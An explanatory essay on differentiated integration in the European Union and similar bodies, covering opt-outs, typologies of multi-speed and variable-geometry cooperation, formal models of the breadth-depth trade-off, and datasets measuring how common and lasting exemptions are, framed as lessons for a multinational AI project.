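# Differentiated Integration and Variable Geometry in International Cooperation

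## What differentiated integration is and the forms it takes

Differentiated integration is cooperation in which the rules of a common organisation do not bind all its members equally. The term comes from the study of the European Union (EU), whose 27 member states make law together in areas including trade, farming, the environment and migration. Most EU rules apply in every member state, but some of the exceptions are large. Denmark keeps its own currency, while most member states use the euro. Ireland is not part of Schengen, the area whose members have abolished routine passport checks at their shared borders. Some countries outside the EU also take part in its arrangements, such as Norway, which belongs to Schengen although it has never joined the EU.

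Political scientists define the term more or less broadly. Frank Schimmelfennig (2021) describes a mechanism that helps a diverse membership agree by "exempting or excluding states that lack willingness or ability". Marco Brunazzo (2019), in *The Evolution of EU Differentiated Integration between Crises and Dilemmas*, uses a legal test, under which integration is differentiated when EU members are not all subject to uniform rules in the fields where the EU has powers. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig's wider definition, in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union*, includes any EU policy whose territory does not match the EU's, so it also covers Norway. None of these definitions quite fits the European Space Agency (ESA), a separate organisation with its own members, but it belongs in the comparison because it dealt with a similar problem by letting members pay for most programmes separately.

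People planning a joint AI project study these cases because the states that might join to fund, govern and build advanced AI systems differ widely in money, computing capacity and willingness to accept common rules. Europe has admitted states on unequal terms for decades, and some of these arrangements stalled.

### How the EU makes law

The European Commission, a body of officials led by one commissioner from each member state, proposes laws and checks that governments apply them. Its proposals go to the Council, which has one minister from each government, and to the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly. In most fields, both must approve a law. The Court of Justice settles disputes about what the law means, and its rulings bind governments.

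The Council usually votes by qualified majority, which requires the support of 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It needs unanimity in taxation, most of foreign policy and a few other fields, which gives each government a veto in those areas.

The EU's primary law consists of the treaties, which governments negotiate and every member state must ratify. Its secondary law is the legislation that the EU institutions make under those treaties. A state that wants an exemption written into primary law needs the consent of every government, including those that want the rules to bind everyone, while an exemption written into secondary law can often pass by qualified majority.

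### Opt-outs, exclusion and non-members

A state can be outside a common policy because it chose to be or because other members kept it out. Denmark has an opt-out from the euro, which it requested and the other governments granted. Romania, by contrast, was excluded from Schengen. It joined the EU in 2007 and wanted to enter, but entry required unanimity among the states already inside, and they did not fully admit it until 2025. Opt-outs and exclusion can look alike on paper, since in both cases a common rule does not apply to one member, so distinguishing them requires knowing the negotiating history.

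The temporary arrangements that accompany enlargement often combine concessions to new members with restrictions on them. Alexander Stubb, who had worked on Finland's side of the Amsterdam Treaty negotiation, calls transition periods "two-way" in his doctoral thesis, *Flexible integration and the Amsterdam Treaty*, because they can give either the newcomer or the existing members time to adapt. When eight central and eastern European states joined in 2004, several obtained extra years to meet costly environmental standards. The same accession treaty let the older members keep workers from those eight states out of their labour markets for up to seven years.

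Leruth and Lord (2015), in *Differentiated integration in the European Union*, credit Schimmelfennig and colleagues with distinguishing internal differentiation, where members opt out, from external differentiation, where non-members opt in. By Leruth and Lord's figure, Norway applies about 75% of EU law, yet it has no vote in the Council that adopts that law, and critics mock the arrangement as "fax democracy". Switzerland negotiates its access treaty by treaty. This spares it some obligations, but its rules lag behind when the EU's change. Unlike either country, a member state with an opt-out still votes on everything else the Union does.

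### From Tindemans to Amsterdam

Members of the EU have had unequal obligations from the start. Brunazzo points out that the 1957 Treaty of Rome, in which six states founded the EU's forerunner, the European Economic Community, already contained territorial limits and exceptions for particular members. Politicians began to argue over the principle of unequal obligations in the 1970s, after Britain, Ireland and Denmark had joined and while a first plan for monetary union was failing. In November 1974 Willy Brandt, who had been West German chancellor until that spring, proposed "graduated integration", in which the stronger economies would integrate first and the weaker ones would follow, with no permanent separation between them.

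Leo Tindemans, the Belgian prime minister, put the same idea in a report that he finished in December 1975 and that appeared in 1976. In the passage that Brunazzo reproduces, Tindemans argued that no programme was credible if it required every state to reach every stage at the same time. He insisted that this did not mean Europe à la carte, since all members would accept the final objective and "it is only the timescales for achievement which vary". Most governments disliked the idea. The smaller states in particular, according to Stubb, feared that it would create classes of membership, and the report was on the agenda of four summits without being discussed.

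Ralf Dahrendorf, a German-British sociologist and former commissioner, made a programme out of the phrase that Tindemans had used as a warning. In a lecture in Florence in November 1979 he called for "common policies where there are common interests", with no constraint on states that could not yet join. He still wanted a short list of decisions binding on everyone, such as a common budget and a customs union, and he expected optional projects to end in common policies more often than not. The text therefore supports Stubb's view that later writers, who have often taken Dahrendorf to mean that members may pick whatever they like, misread him. Dahrendorf's evidence was the European Monetary System, a scheme for steadying exchange rates that had begun that year without Britain and was, he thought, already attracting outsiders, but a few months of success was weak support for a general rule.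 Also in 1979, three former officials and ministers whom the governments had asked for advice rejected any permanent two-tier Community and would allow differentiated solutions only where no practical alternative existed.

Stubb reports that in 1984 the lawyer Claus-Dieter Ehlermann had already identified over a hundred instances of differentiation in Community law and court decisions, and concluded that it would never need a treaty amendment of its own. But the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 let Britain and Denmark stay out of the single currency, and the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 created a general procedure by which some members could go ahead without the rest. The Amsterdam negotiators used the term "closer cooperation", which was milder than the "hard core" of states that two German politicians, Wolfgang Schäuble and Karl Lamers, had written of in 1994, to a hostile reception.

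### Time, space and matter

Stubb refers to studies that found at least 37 English terms for the various forms of differentiated integration, 17 French ones and six German. In a 1996 article he reduced them to three types, each tied to one variable, and his thesis restates the scheme with examples.

Multi-speed integration differentiates states by time. Those that are able and willing pursue a common objective first, on the assumption that the others will follow. Stubb's leading example is monetary union. Eleven states adopted the euro in 1999, and more joined as they met the entry tests.

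Variable geometry is differentiation by space, meaning by *who* takes part. It allows a lasting separation between a more integrated group and the rest, on the premise that some differences will not go away. The standard example is the original Schengen Agreement, which five of the European Community's then ten members signed in 1985 as a treaty outside Community law. Stubb also classes the European Space Agency and the aircraft maker Airbus as variable geometry.

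In a Europe à la carte, integration varies by matter, meaning the policy areas each state joins. Members choose these areas as if from a menu and commit only to a minimum of common objectives. One example was Denmark's opt-out from EU defence cooperation, which it gave up in 2022.

Stubb also expects the types to differ in how they are funded and how they affect the shared body of law. Multi-speed integration draws on the common budget and leaves the shared law intact. Variable geometry and à la carte need special budgets, and à la carte, in his view, undermines the shared law. A given arrangement may not match these expectations.

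Stubb's scheme became the standard one, but its categories overlap. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig accept the distinction between temporary and permanent differences, but object that space and matter do not distinguish one arrangement from another, since every arrangement leaves out some territory and concerns some policy. They see the real contrast as between fixed membership, where the same states form the inner group each time, and flexible membership, where the group changes from one policy to the next. The confusion is visible in their own summary of Stubb, which lists variable geometry under matter, although Stubb's table lists it under space. Les Metcalfe tied variable geometry to *what* and à la carte to *who*, the reverse of Stubb's pairing, and wondered whether à la carte was a special case of variable geometry. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig's objection is sound, and it leaves two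 usable questions: whether a difference expires, and whether the same states are always left out.

### Speeds, tiers and menus

A later division rests on two similar questions. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2020), in *Differentiated EU integration*, examined exemptions across the EU's treaties and legislation and asked what pattern they formed. In a multi-speed Europe, exemptions lapse as states catch up. In a multi-tier Europe, lasting exemptions accumulate in the same states, which form a less integrated periphery around a core. A multi-menu Europe also has lasting exemptions, but they apply to different states in different fields, so no single core emerges. Schimmelfennig and Winzen found mostly the multi-speed pattern, with some tiers around a core that stays open to latecomers. *Mapping Differentiated Integration*, a chapter on the same question, reports no sign of the multi-menu pattern.

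The two schemes agree about multi-speed integration but classify lasting differences differently, because Stubb looks at each arrangement separately while Schimmelfennig and Winzen look at the overall pattern. Under Stubb's scheme, Denmark's exemption from the euro is à la carte, because one state declined one item. Under Schimmelfennig and Winzen's, the same exemption counts towards a multi-tier Europe, because Denmark and, until it left the EU, Britain collected lasting exemptions in several fields and so formed a small periphery.

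They also cover different material. Stubb's variable geometry includes ventures outside the EU's legal framework, such as ESA and the early Schengen, while the later study counts exemptions within the EU's own law. The later study did not find a multi-menu Europe, but this is weak evidence about organisations built on optional programmes from the start. Stubb's categories are more useful for designing an arrangement, but finding out whether a union is splitting into classes of members requires the later study's scheme.

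### Seven arrangements compared

Neither scheme covers money or adequately addresses who decides which states may join, so the table adds both. Four of its entries need explaining. The Danish opt-outs are the exemptions Denmark obtained after its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, together with its earlier exemption from the euro. Enhanced cooperation, the present form of the Amsterdam procedure, allows a group of at least nine member states to legislate among themselves through the EU's institutions. The Fiscal Compact is a treaty on budget discipline that 25 of the then 27 members signed in 2012. Under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), which began in 2017, participating states make defence commitments to one another and run joint military projects.

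| Arrangement | Inside or outside the common law | Temporary or permanent | Who decides on entry | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen | Outside at first; inside EU law since 1999 | Temporary for members awaiting admission; lasting for Ireland | For EU members, the states already inside, by unanimity in the Council | Each state for its own borders, with support from the EU budget |
| Euro | Inside | Temporary in law for most non-participants; lasting for Denmark | The Council, by qualified majority, after applying the treaty's entry tests | Mainly participants, whose central banks supply most of the European Central Bank's capital |
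| Danish opt-outs | Inside, through protocols to the treaties | Lasting until Denmark gives them up | Denmark; for the euro it must also pass the entry tests | Denmark pays only administrative costs for measures that do not bind it |
| Enhanced cooperation | Inside | Usually no end date; open to latecomers | The Council authorises the start; the Commission normally approves latecomers | Participants, apart from administrative costs, unless the Council unanimously decides otherwise |
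| Fiscal Compact | Outside | Meant as temporary, with later transfer into EU law | Each EU state, by ratifying | No common fund; each state bears its own costs |
| PESCO | Inside | Lasting | Participating states, by qualified majority in the Council | States in each project, with EU grants for some |
| European Space Agency | Outside EU law; inside the agency's own convention | Lasting organisation; optional programmes of limited length | Existing members admit new ones unanimously; each member then chooses its optional programmes | Subscribers pay for optional programmes; all members pay for the compulsory ones |

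The duration column is the least reliable because it records what the law provides, and states do not always follow the law. Sweden has no opt-out from the euro and is legally required to adopt it, yet it has stayed out since joining the EU in 1995 by not meeting one of the entry conditions.

Forms of differentiated integration differ most in how tightly existing participants control entry. Existing participants decide whether a state may join Schengen or the euro, probably because one member's weak border or unsound public finances can harm all the others. By contrast, a member of the European Space Agency (ESA) can join an optional programme by subscribing to it, and if it contributes little, the main consequence is that its own firms receive fewer contracts.

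## Why unequal commitments can bring more states in

When one rule binds every member of an organisation, and every member must consent to it, the rule can be no stricter than the least willing member will accept. Founders must therefore choose between many members with light obligations and a few members with heavy ones. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth, the number of members, and depth, how far those members go beyond what they would have done anyway. Unequal commitments can remove the trade-off for some kinds of cooperation, though they have drawbacks.

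### One rule for five states

Suppose five states are considering paying into a common project that is worth the sum of their payments. The most they would pay is 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 units, respectively. If every member must pay the same amount, raising that amount brings in more from each member but drives some states away.

| Payment per member | States that accept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
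| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The only uniform rule that all five states accept yields 5 units in total. A club of three states contributing 6 units each yields 18, more than under any other uniform rule, so founders who care mainly about the project have good reason to leave the other two out.

### Letting the most willing start

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, used this reasoning to propose a strategy of starting with the most committed states and admitting the others in sequence. They argued that large organisations that start small tend to become deeper than those that start large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their model with eleven states ordered by how much pollution each would allow into a shared body of water, from state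 1, which wants the strictest limit, to state 11, which wants the loosest. The members vote on a single limit that binds them all.

Under simple majority voting, members adopt the limit that the median member prefers, because it would beat any other proposal. If all eleven states are members, the median is state 6. If only states 1 to 5 are members, the median is state 3, which prefers a much stricter limit. But that limit does not cover pollution from the other six states, so the smaller organisation is not necessarily better for the water. The strategy is meant to make up for this later by admitting each outsider once it becomes willing to accept a strict limit.

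If the outsiders' preferences never change, the strategy fails under simple majority voting, because the median moves back to state 6 once all eleven states are members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed a two-thirds majority instead, and a calculation with the same eleven states shows how this higher threshold can preserve the founders' stricter limit. Five founders who begin with no limit and tighten it step by step need four votes for each step, so they stop at the level state 4 prefers. After the other six join, loosening the limit takes eight of eleven votes, but only seven states want to loosen it. If all eleven had founded the organisation together, each tightening would have needed eight votes, and they would have stopped at the much looser level state 8 prefers.

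The strategy depends on a single policy for everyone, founders who can keep other states waiting, outvoted members who obey, and latecomers who accept a limit they had no part in setting. Applicants to the EU are in roughly the same position as these latecomers. Winzen and Schimmelfennig point out in *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties* that applicants cannot negotiate over existing EU law, apart from transition periods. Most international organisations have less to offer applicants than the EU does, and a state that dislikes their terms can stay out.

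### When each state has its own level

Gilligan objects to the assumption that all members must adopt a single policy. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, set different emission levels for the states it bound, and many other agreements allow similar differences. If two states are committed to cleaning up a shared sea and a third is reluctant, the first two can offer the third a looser limit to bring it in. They have no reason to loosen their own limits, because the third state wants to pollute more itself and gains nothing when its neighbours pollute more.

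His formal model gives each state *i* a level of pollution *x*ᵢ, which it chooses, and a preferred level *z*ᵢ for itself. It would like every other state to emit nothing. Its utility is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ²

where the sum runs over all the other states. The first term is the cost of moving away from its own preferred level, and the second is the harm that it suffers from the others. Without a treaty each state emits *z*ᵢ, and all of them do worse than they could by cutting together.

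The states know one another's preferences and bargain in rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen state proposes which states to invite and a separate limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any of them refuses, bargaining moves to another round, and the delay leaves every state worse off. Once a treaty is in force, its members punish cheating by going back to their preferred levels for a fixed number of periods. The proposer therefore has to offer each invited state terms good enough that it will sign and not cheat.

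Gilligan proves that the proposer will invite every state that matters to the problem, and that adding a member never loosens the other members' limits, except possibly the proposer's own. When a new member cuts its pollution even slightly, the others become better off than they need to be to sign, so the proposer can set them tighter limits.

In his numerical example, four states would each like to emit 1 unit and a fifth would like to emit 2, so without a treaty they emit 6 in total. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5, of which the fifth state emits 2, and a treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2. The fifth state makes the smallest proportional cut, from 2 to 1.34. When it joins, the ordinary members' limits nevertheless fall from 0.33 each to 0.11, while the proposer's limit rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.51.

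The fifth state would be better off outside that treaty, with a utility of −0.55 rather than −0.74. It signs because the model requires every invited state to agree, so its refusal would leave all the others polluting as before. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation. Real treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them, so a reluctant state can hope that enough others will ratify without it. The model therefore shows that unequal terms make a broad and deep treaty possible, but it largely leaves out the temptation not to join. Gilligan chose a problem in which outsiders share the benefits because he regarded it as the harder case. He expects the result to hold where members can keep the benefits to themselves, but he did not model that.

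When he puts a single limit for everyone back into his own model, the trade-off returns. The limit becomes a weighted average of what all the members want, and he notes that it is easy to construct cases in which no single limit could include everybody. The trade-off also appears in a model by London, Slantchev and Stone that he describes, which involves no voting. In that model, a dominant state asks each member for the same percentage of its national income. Smaller states will not accept as high a percentage as larger ones, so the dominant state may leave some of them out. Uniformity therefore produces the trade-off under quite different decision rules. Some kinds of cooperation nevertheless require uniformity, such as a customs union, which needs one external tariff, or a currency union, which needs one money supply.

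The evidence from real agreements is mixed. Gilligan's main historical example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 states founded in 1947. They admitted highly protectionist countries such as India, and he found no sign that anyone worried about the effect on depth. But the lack of debate at the founding is weak evidence about later growth, and *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, raises the possibility that a trade-off emerges as members are added. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off instead occurs when a group of states first concludes a trade agreement, and not in the agreements that follow.

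Depth has no single measure. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, reject the simple form of the dilemma because agreements differ along several dimensions, including how specific their obligations are. Duration also matters. In the formal model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, the states concerned do better under broad, shallow and short-lived agreements than under narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

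### What leaders ask in return

In the five-state example, unequal terms raise total contributions by 4 units, from 18 to 22. The three leaders still contribute 6 each, and the other two states join at 3 and 1.

This assumes that the leaders do not mind other states giving less. Suppose instead that they insist every state give at least half as much as each leader does. The minimum is then 3, which the fourth state can just meet and the fifth cannot. The fifth state must leave, and the total is 21. The leaders could keep the fifth state only by cutting their own payments to 2 each, and the project would then raise at most 10. A minimum of two-thirds would exclude the fourth state too and bring the total back to 18.

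A minimum payment can make sense even if the project loses one unit because of it. If each leader would otherwise cut its own payment by half a unit, because its voters object to carrying the others, the project would lose 1.5 units to keep 1. A minimum also limits bluffing. The example assumes that everyone knows what each state would accept, but in practice a state that negotiates its own terms has an incentive to understate its willingness to pay. If the third state could convince the others that it would pay only 3, it would halve its payment. Gilligan's model similarly gives the lightest obligation to the state that most wants to pollute, although its states cannot lie about what they want.

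Negotiating separate terms also takes time and staff. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes a choice between two kinds of waste. A uniform agreement offers the same inducement to states with different compliance costs, so some get more than they need. Tailored agreements avoid this but multiply the work of negotiating. With five states that work is probably small, but it grows with each additional set of terms.

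### Which goods attract outsiders

The discussion so far has assumed that a state that stays out only withholds its own contribution. It may also benefit without contributing, or damage what the participants have built, and these possibilities affect whether it will eventually join. *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?* (Kölliker 2001) bases a theory of differentiated integration on these effects. It asks whether, after some EU members go ahead, the reluctant ones follow or stay out for good.

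He argued that the answer depends on what type of good the cooperation produces. Economists sort goods into six types, based on whether providers can exclude outsiders and whether an additional user increases, reduces or doesn't change everyone else's benefit.

| Effect of an extra user on the others | Outsiders can be excluded | Outsiders cannot be excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Increases their benefit | Excludable network good | Open network good |
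| Leaves it unchanged | Club good | Public good |
| Reduces it | Private good | Common-pool resource |

Kölliker expected reluctant states to be most likely to join arrangements with excludable network effects, such as a payment system closed to non-members. Each state that joins gives the other members more people to trade with, so the disadvantage of staying out grows with every new member. A state that had good reason to stay out when the group had five members may therefore benefit from joining once it has fifteen.

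Common-pool resources are at the other end of his ranking. If some states limit their catch in a shared fishing ground, the fish recover, and a state that agreed to no limit catches more. The larger the group that holds back, the more an outsider gains by not joining. Participants also see the outsider taking what they gave up, which gives them a reason to leave. Similarly, a state that stays out of an agreement on minimum tax rates for company profits can attract firms from the states inside it.

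The other four types fall between these extremes. A club good, such as access to a trained AI model, gives outsiders a reason to join, and participants have little reason to turn away a newcomer that contributes its share. Outsiders also want to join when the benefit is a private good, such as time on a shared supercomputer, but each newcomer leaves less for existing participants. A public good, such as cleaner air, reaches outsiders whether or not they contribute, so they have little reason to join, although they do no damage by staying out. An open network good, such as a freely published technical standard, is similar, except that participants gain when outsiders use it.

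Kölliker compared the theory with four European policies. Three had succeeded and looked to him like excludable network goods: monetary union, Schengen and the Dublin Convention, which determines which state must handle an asylum claim. The fourth, tax harmonisation, had run into great difficulty, and he classed it as a common-pool problem. All four fit the theory, but they represent only the two ends of a six-step ranking and leave the middle untested. Classifying a policy also depends partly on judgement, and someone who already knows how the policy turned out may favour the label that fits the theory.

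Both of Kölliker's extremes involve externalities, which are benefits or costs that pass between participants and non-participants. Schimmelfennig takes up the idea in *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union* but is less optimistic, concluding that large externalities of either kind make differentiation unlikely or short-lived. When benefits leak to outsiders, as they would from an ambitious climate policy, states hesitate to go ahead and participants gradually leave. When cooperation harms outsiders, for example by diverting foreign investment into a market they have not joined, the outsiders press to join. Kölliker would count the second case as a success because everyone ends up inside. The two largely agree about the mechanism but differ over whether the aim is lasting division or eventual reunion, which the designer of an organisation has to settle first.

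### Demand for exemptions and supply of them

Governments do not always agree on unequal terms, even when those terms would leave everyone better off. Schimmelfennig and Winzen explain the outcome through demand and supply. Demand arises when states differ and major decisions need everyone's consent. If all members wanted the same thing, nobody would ask for an exemption, and if a majority could decide, it could outvote the dissenters.

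States differ in their preferences and capacities. Some governments do not want to share control over their currency or their police. Others are willing but lack the money or the administration to apply a demanding rule. Either they or the richer members may then ask for a delay, as both did in the 2004 enlargement.

Bargaining power determines whose demands prevail. *Grand theories, differentiated integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen 2019) traces this power to how satisfied a government is with the status quo and how well it could manage without the others. When members revise the EU's treaties, a government that opposes the change is content with the existing treaty and can block the new one. To go ahead, the others must give it an exemption or conclude a separate treaty outside EU law. When a country applies for membership, the existing members have the advantage because it needs their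 market far more than they need its.

Winzen and Schimmelfennig tested this on the treaties from Maastricht to Croatia's accession treaty. In treaty revisions, exemptions went mainly to countries where many citizens identify exclusively with their own nation, and only in core state powers such as money and border control. In accession treaties, exemptions applied more often to poorer entrants, though this evidence was less consistent. By the same reasoning, the state that gives 1 in the five-state example might be too poor to give more, or it might be rich and know that the others need its signature.

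Supply also depends on externalities, the type of policy, and whether the group that wants to go ahead is large enough to deal with the problem. Schimmelfennig argues that voluntary participation defeats the purpose of a policy that redistributes money or shares risk. If members can leave a common insurance fund, those with the lowest risks go first, which raises the cost for the rest and gives the next-safest member a reason to follow. He also thinks that states will rarely accept different versions of basic values such as the rule of law, even where different versions would be workable.

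Institutional rules are the remaining condition, and they make exemptions easiest to arrange at the beginning, before members have come to depend on one another. Where states have not yet cooperated, those that want to start need no one's permission. Once all the members share a policy, any of them can veto a change to the treaty behind it, and the Commission, the Parliament and the Court generally prefer uniform rules. A state that wants to reduce its existing obligations is in the weakest position, because each of the others can refuse.

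This account covers more of the politics than Gilligan's or Kölliker's but is less precise, because its conditions can conflict and it gives them no weights. Schimmelfennig and Winzen's statistical study of treaty-making between 1992 and 2016 partly fills this gap. Differences in wealth, differences in national identity and earlier exemptions were all associated with new exemptions. A model that combined several theories performed better than any single theory but still left much unexplained.

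### When one exemption leads to another

*Institutional hokey-pokey* (Jensen and Slapin, 2012) uses a spatial model, which places states according to how much integration each prefers, to study what follows from an initial opt-out. According to Schimmelfennig and Winzen, the remaining states agree on further steps more easily once the least willing have opted out, and the gap between the two groups widens. The model also allows for what Jensen and Slapin call "opt-out cascades", in which one exemption leads to more.

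The five states illustrate how exemptions might cascade. Under a single rule that needs everyone's consent, they settle on 1 unit each. If the fifth state obtains an exemption and contributes nothing, the other four can agree on 3 each, and if the fourth then does the same, the remaining three can agree on 6 each. The total rises from 5 to 12 to 18. The least willing member is now the state that will contribute no more than 6. If it also takes an exemption, the last two can move up to 8 each. The remaining states want every one of these steps, even the last, which lowers the total to 16.

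Jensen and Slapin's theory implies that exempting one state can lead another to opt out. If the exempted state had been helping to hold down the common level of commitment, that level can rise beyond what a previously comfortable participant will accept. If the theory is right, opt-outs in a field should tend to come in succession, with later ones following increases in what participants must do. Gilligan's model cannot produce this sequence, because its bargaining ends with one treaty in the first round, and Kölliker's theory is about whether outsiders join.

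Formal theory does not show that this is the usual course. Winzen and Schimmelfennig cite a 2015 analysis by Hvidsten and Hovi in which short-term division and discontent can coexist with long-term unity. The type of good probably matters too. A state that leaves an excludable network loses access to it, which discourages others from following, whereas a state that stops observing a fishing limit gains from the restraint of those who remain. Participants can also guard against a cascade by requiring that all of them agree to any increase. The third state could then keep the level at 6 and stay, but the other two could not go further without its consent.

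## How common exemptions are and how long they last

In theory, exemptions can become rarer as outsiders join, or multiply as one leads to another. Teams led by Katharina Holzinger in Konstanz and Frank Schimmelfennig in Zurich compiled two datasets of exemptions in EU law. EUDIFF1 covers the treaties, and EUDIFF2 covers the legislation made under them. Researchers' main conclusion from these datasets is that most exemptions are temporary.

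### What the datasets count

EUDIFF1 lists every treaty article in force in each year from 1952 to 2020 and records which member states it did not bind. It includes accession treaties and six agreements that members made among themselves outside EU law. EUDIFF2 does the same for regulations, directives and some decisions from 1958 to 2018, but its main unit is the whole legal act rather than the article. In *Opting out from European Union legislation*, Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues (2017) built the first version of EUDIFF2, which ended in 2012, by having coders go through the EU's Official Journal year by year and mark every act that formally exempted at least one state from a rule binding the others.

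Both datasets treat opt-outs and exclusions alike. They record only whether a rule formally applies, so they do not count governments that break it. EUDIFF2 also separates exemptions that a state has from those that an act only makes available, for example by letting governments apply to the Commission for one. Both datasets omit most treaties that members have made with each other outside EU law. Chiocchetti (2023), in *Datasets on legal integration and differentiation in the EU (1958-2020)*, created a third dataset, EUDIFF3, to cover these. None of the three datasets records proposals that collapsed because a government did not get the exemption it wanted.

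The share of EU law that is differentiated depends on how it is measured. One measure counts an article or act as differentiated if even one state is exempt from it. A stricter measure divides the number of exemptions by the number of "opportunities" for them. If 1,000 articles are in force in a union of 27 states, there are 27,000 opportunities that year, and one state's exemption from one article counts as one exemption out of 27,000. InDivEU, a research project on differentiation, published both measures in *What is differentiated integration?* (2022).

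| | Treaties (EUDIFF1) | Legislation (EUDIFF2) |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 1952–2020 | 1958–2018 |
| Differentiated articles or acts, whole period | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Opportunities used, whole period | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Differentiated articles or acts, final year | 34.4% (388 of 1,127) | 14.4% (204 of 1,414) |
| Opportunities used, final year | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Turning point in opportunities used | Peak of 11.3% in 2006 | Low of 1.2% in 2008 |

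In 2020, more than a third of treaty articles exempted at least one member state, but those articles exempted only three or four states on average. As a result, over 95% of pairings of an article with a member state carried no exemption.

Duttle and colleagues report a higher figure for legislation, finding that 752 (17%) of the 4,456 acts adopted between 1958 and 2012 exempted at least one state at some point. The InDivEU figure is lower, probably because it also counts the years before an exemption began or after it ended. Only 2,052 of the 58,439 articles in the 4,456 acts carried an exemption. Acts with exemptions had them in fewer than three articles on average, while the average act had thirteen articles, so a law with exemptions usually still binds every state in most of its provisions.

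### Peaks, policies and states

Treaty exemptions were rare until the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, and they multiplied when central and eastern European states joined from 2004. In legislation, Duttle and colleagues found exemptions from the beginning, generally in 10 to 20% of the acts in force until 1990 and in 5 to 10% afterwards, with signs of a new rise since the 2000s. The number of these exemptions mostly peaked after enlargements. The highest peak came in 1990, when German reunification brought East Germany into the Community without the usual accession negotiations. Germany received 98 new temporary exemptions, most of which expired after five years. Treaty revisions had no comparable immediate effect on exemptions in legislation.

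Exemptions are often granted well after a law is adopted. Only 38% of those in EUDIFF2 date from the first stage of an act's life, and it took eleven years for the share to reach 75%. A state may discover that it cannot manage part of a law only when applying it, and a country that joins later may need an exemption from a law it had no part in making.

Schimmelfennig and Tekin, in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, extended the treaty data to early 2023 and counted more simply. They treat each unbroken period in which a state is outside a policy as one exemption, so Denmark's opt-out from the euro counts once, however many articles it affects. They found 61 exemptions in force, the fewest since the 2004 enlargement. Britain, which had held about a seventh of the total, had left the EU, Croatia had just entered both the euro and Schengen, and no new member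 had joined for a decade. The number has probably fallen further, since Bulgaria and Romania fully entered Schengen in 2025 and Bulgaria adopted the euro in 2026.

Over 90% of treaty exemptions concern the internal market, Schengen or monetary union. Internal market exemptions come almost entirely from enlargement, while those in the other two fields also come from treaty revisions. In legislation, exemptions from market and farming rules have become less common, while those in justice, policing, migration and monetary policy have increased sharply since the early 1990s. These four fields are core state powers, as are defence and taxation.

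A few countries account for much of the total. Belgium and the Netherlands each obtained fewer than two new legislative exemptions a year on average, while Britain and Denmark each obtained five or more. Most groups of new members start with many exemptions, or collect them in their first years, and then converge on the founders' level. But for Britain, Denmark and Ireland, which joined together in 1973, the number of exemptions increased from the early 1990s, nearly all in core state powers.

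### Instrumental and constitutional exemptions

Schimmelfennig and Winzen explain this pattern by distinguishing two purposes of differentiation. Instrumental differentiation helps states adjust to the burdens of integration, chiefly when new members join. The delays on both sides in 2004 are an example. Constitutional differentiation accommodates states that object in principle to sharing control over core state powers, even if they could easily apply the common rules.

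The reasons for an instrumental exemption weaken over time as firms adapt, wages rise and administrations gain experience. The treaty often sets an end date as well. Constitutional exemptions usually have no end date. They rest on national identity, which changes slowly, and some followed referendums that governments lost, so a government that wants to give one up may have to win another referendum. When the EU passes a new law in a field where a state has a treaty opt-out, that law generally does not bind the state either, so its obligations can diverge further from those of other members without any new decision by that state.

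The evidence on who obtains exemptions broadly fits this account. Exemptions are linked to national identity and, among new members, to poverty. InDivEU also finds that among older members, the richer ones have slightly more exemptions. A country's size, which might indicate how little it depends on the others, has no significant effect. These tests use rough proxies for how much each government needed a given agreement. Nobody has measured that need directly, partly because doing so would require data on failed negotiations.

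*Attitudes of national decision-makers towards differentiated integration in the European Union* (Telle, Badulescu and Fernandes, 2022) also discusses dependence, capacity and identity. A researcher for each of the 27 member states searched government programmes, leaders' speeches and parliamentary debates, and rated the government's attitude on a five-point scale. Politicians viewed both temporary and permanent differentiation slightly negatively, and more so in countries that others had kept out of a policy for a long time. Politicians in countries that had chosen an opt-out were no keener on the principle, apparently because they also wanted influence in the EU. Smaller states favoured temporary differentiation, and support for permanent differentiation was higher in larger states. The results are tentative because each country has only one score and parliaments seldom discussed the subject.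 They also concern attitudes rather than the causes of opt-outs.

### How many end, and when

Enlargement had produced far more treaty exemptions than deeper cooperation among members, but its exemptions tended to be shorter-lived. Schimmelfennig and Tekin report that almost 90% of them had expired by early 2023, while more than 40% of all those agreed when members deepened their cooperation in core state powers were still in force.

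The 90% covers both the delays that newcomers wanted and the restrictions that older members imposed on them, so it does not show how quickly the imposed ones ended. Telle and colleagues cite earlier work by Schimmelfennig in which exemptions that states wanted were more common than exclusions. Restrictions with a deadline, such as those on workers from the 2004 entrants, which could last at most seven years, ended by that deadline. Exclusions that last until a state meets certain conditions end less predictably, especially where one existing member can block entry. For example, existing members fully admitted Romania to Schengen long after technical assessments had found it ready.

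InDivEU classes 19.6% of exemptions in EU legislation between 1958 and 2018 as temporary by design, 35.3% as having expired although no end date was set, and 45.0% as permanent. It describes the pattern as predominantly multi-speed and notes that many of the recent exemptions it classes as permanent will probably expire too, though 45% is still a large minority. Exemptions also end when the EU repeals the law that contained them, and all of Britain's ended when it left, so an expiry does not always mean that a state caught up with the others.

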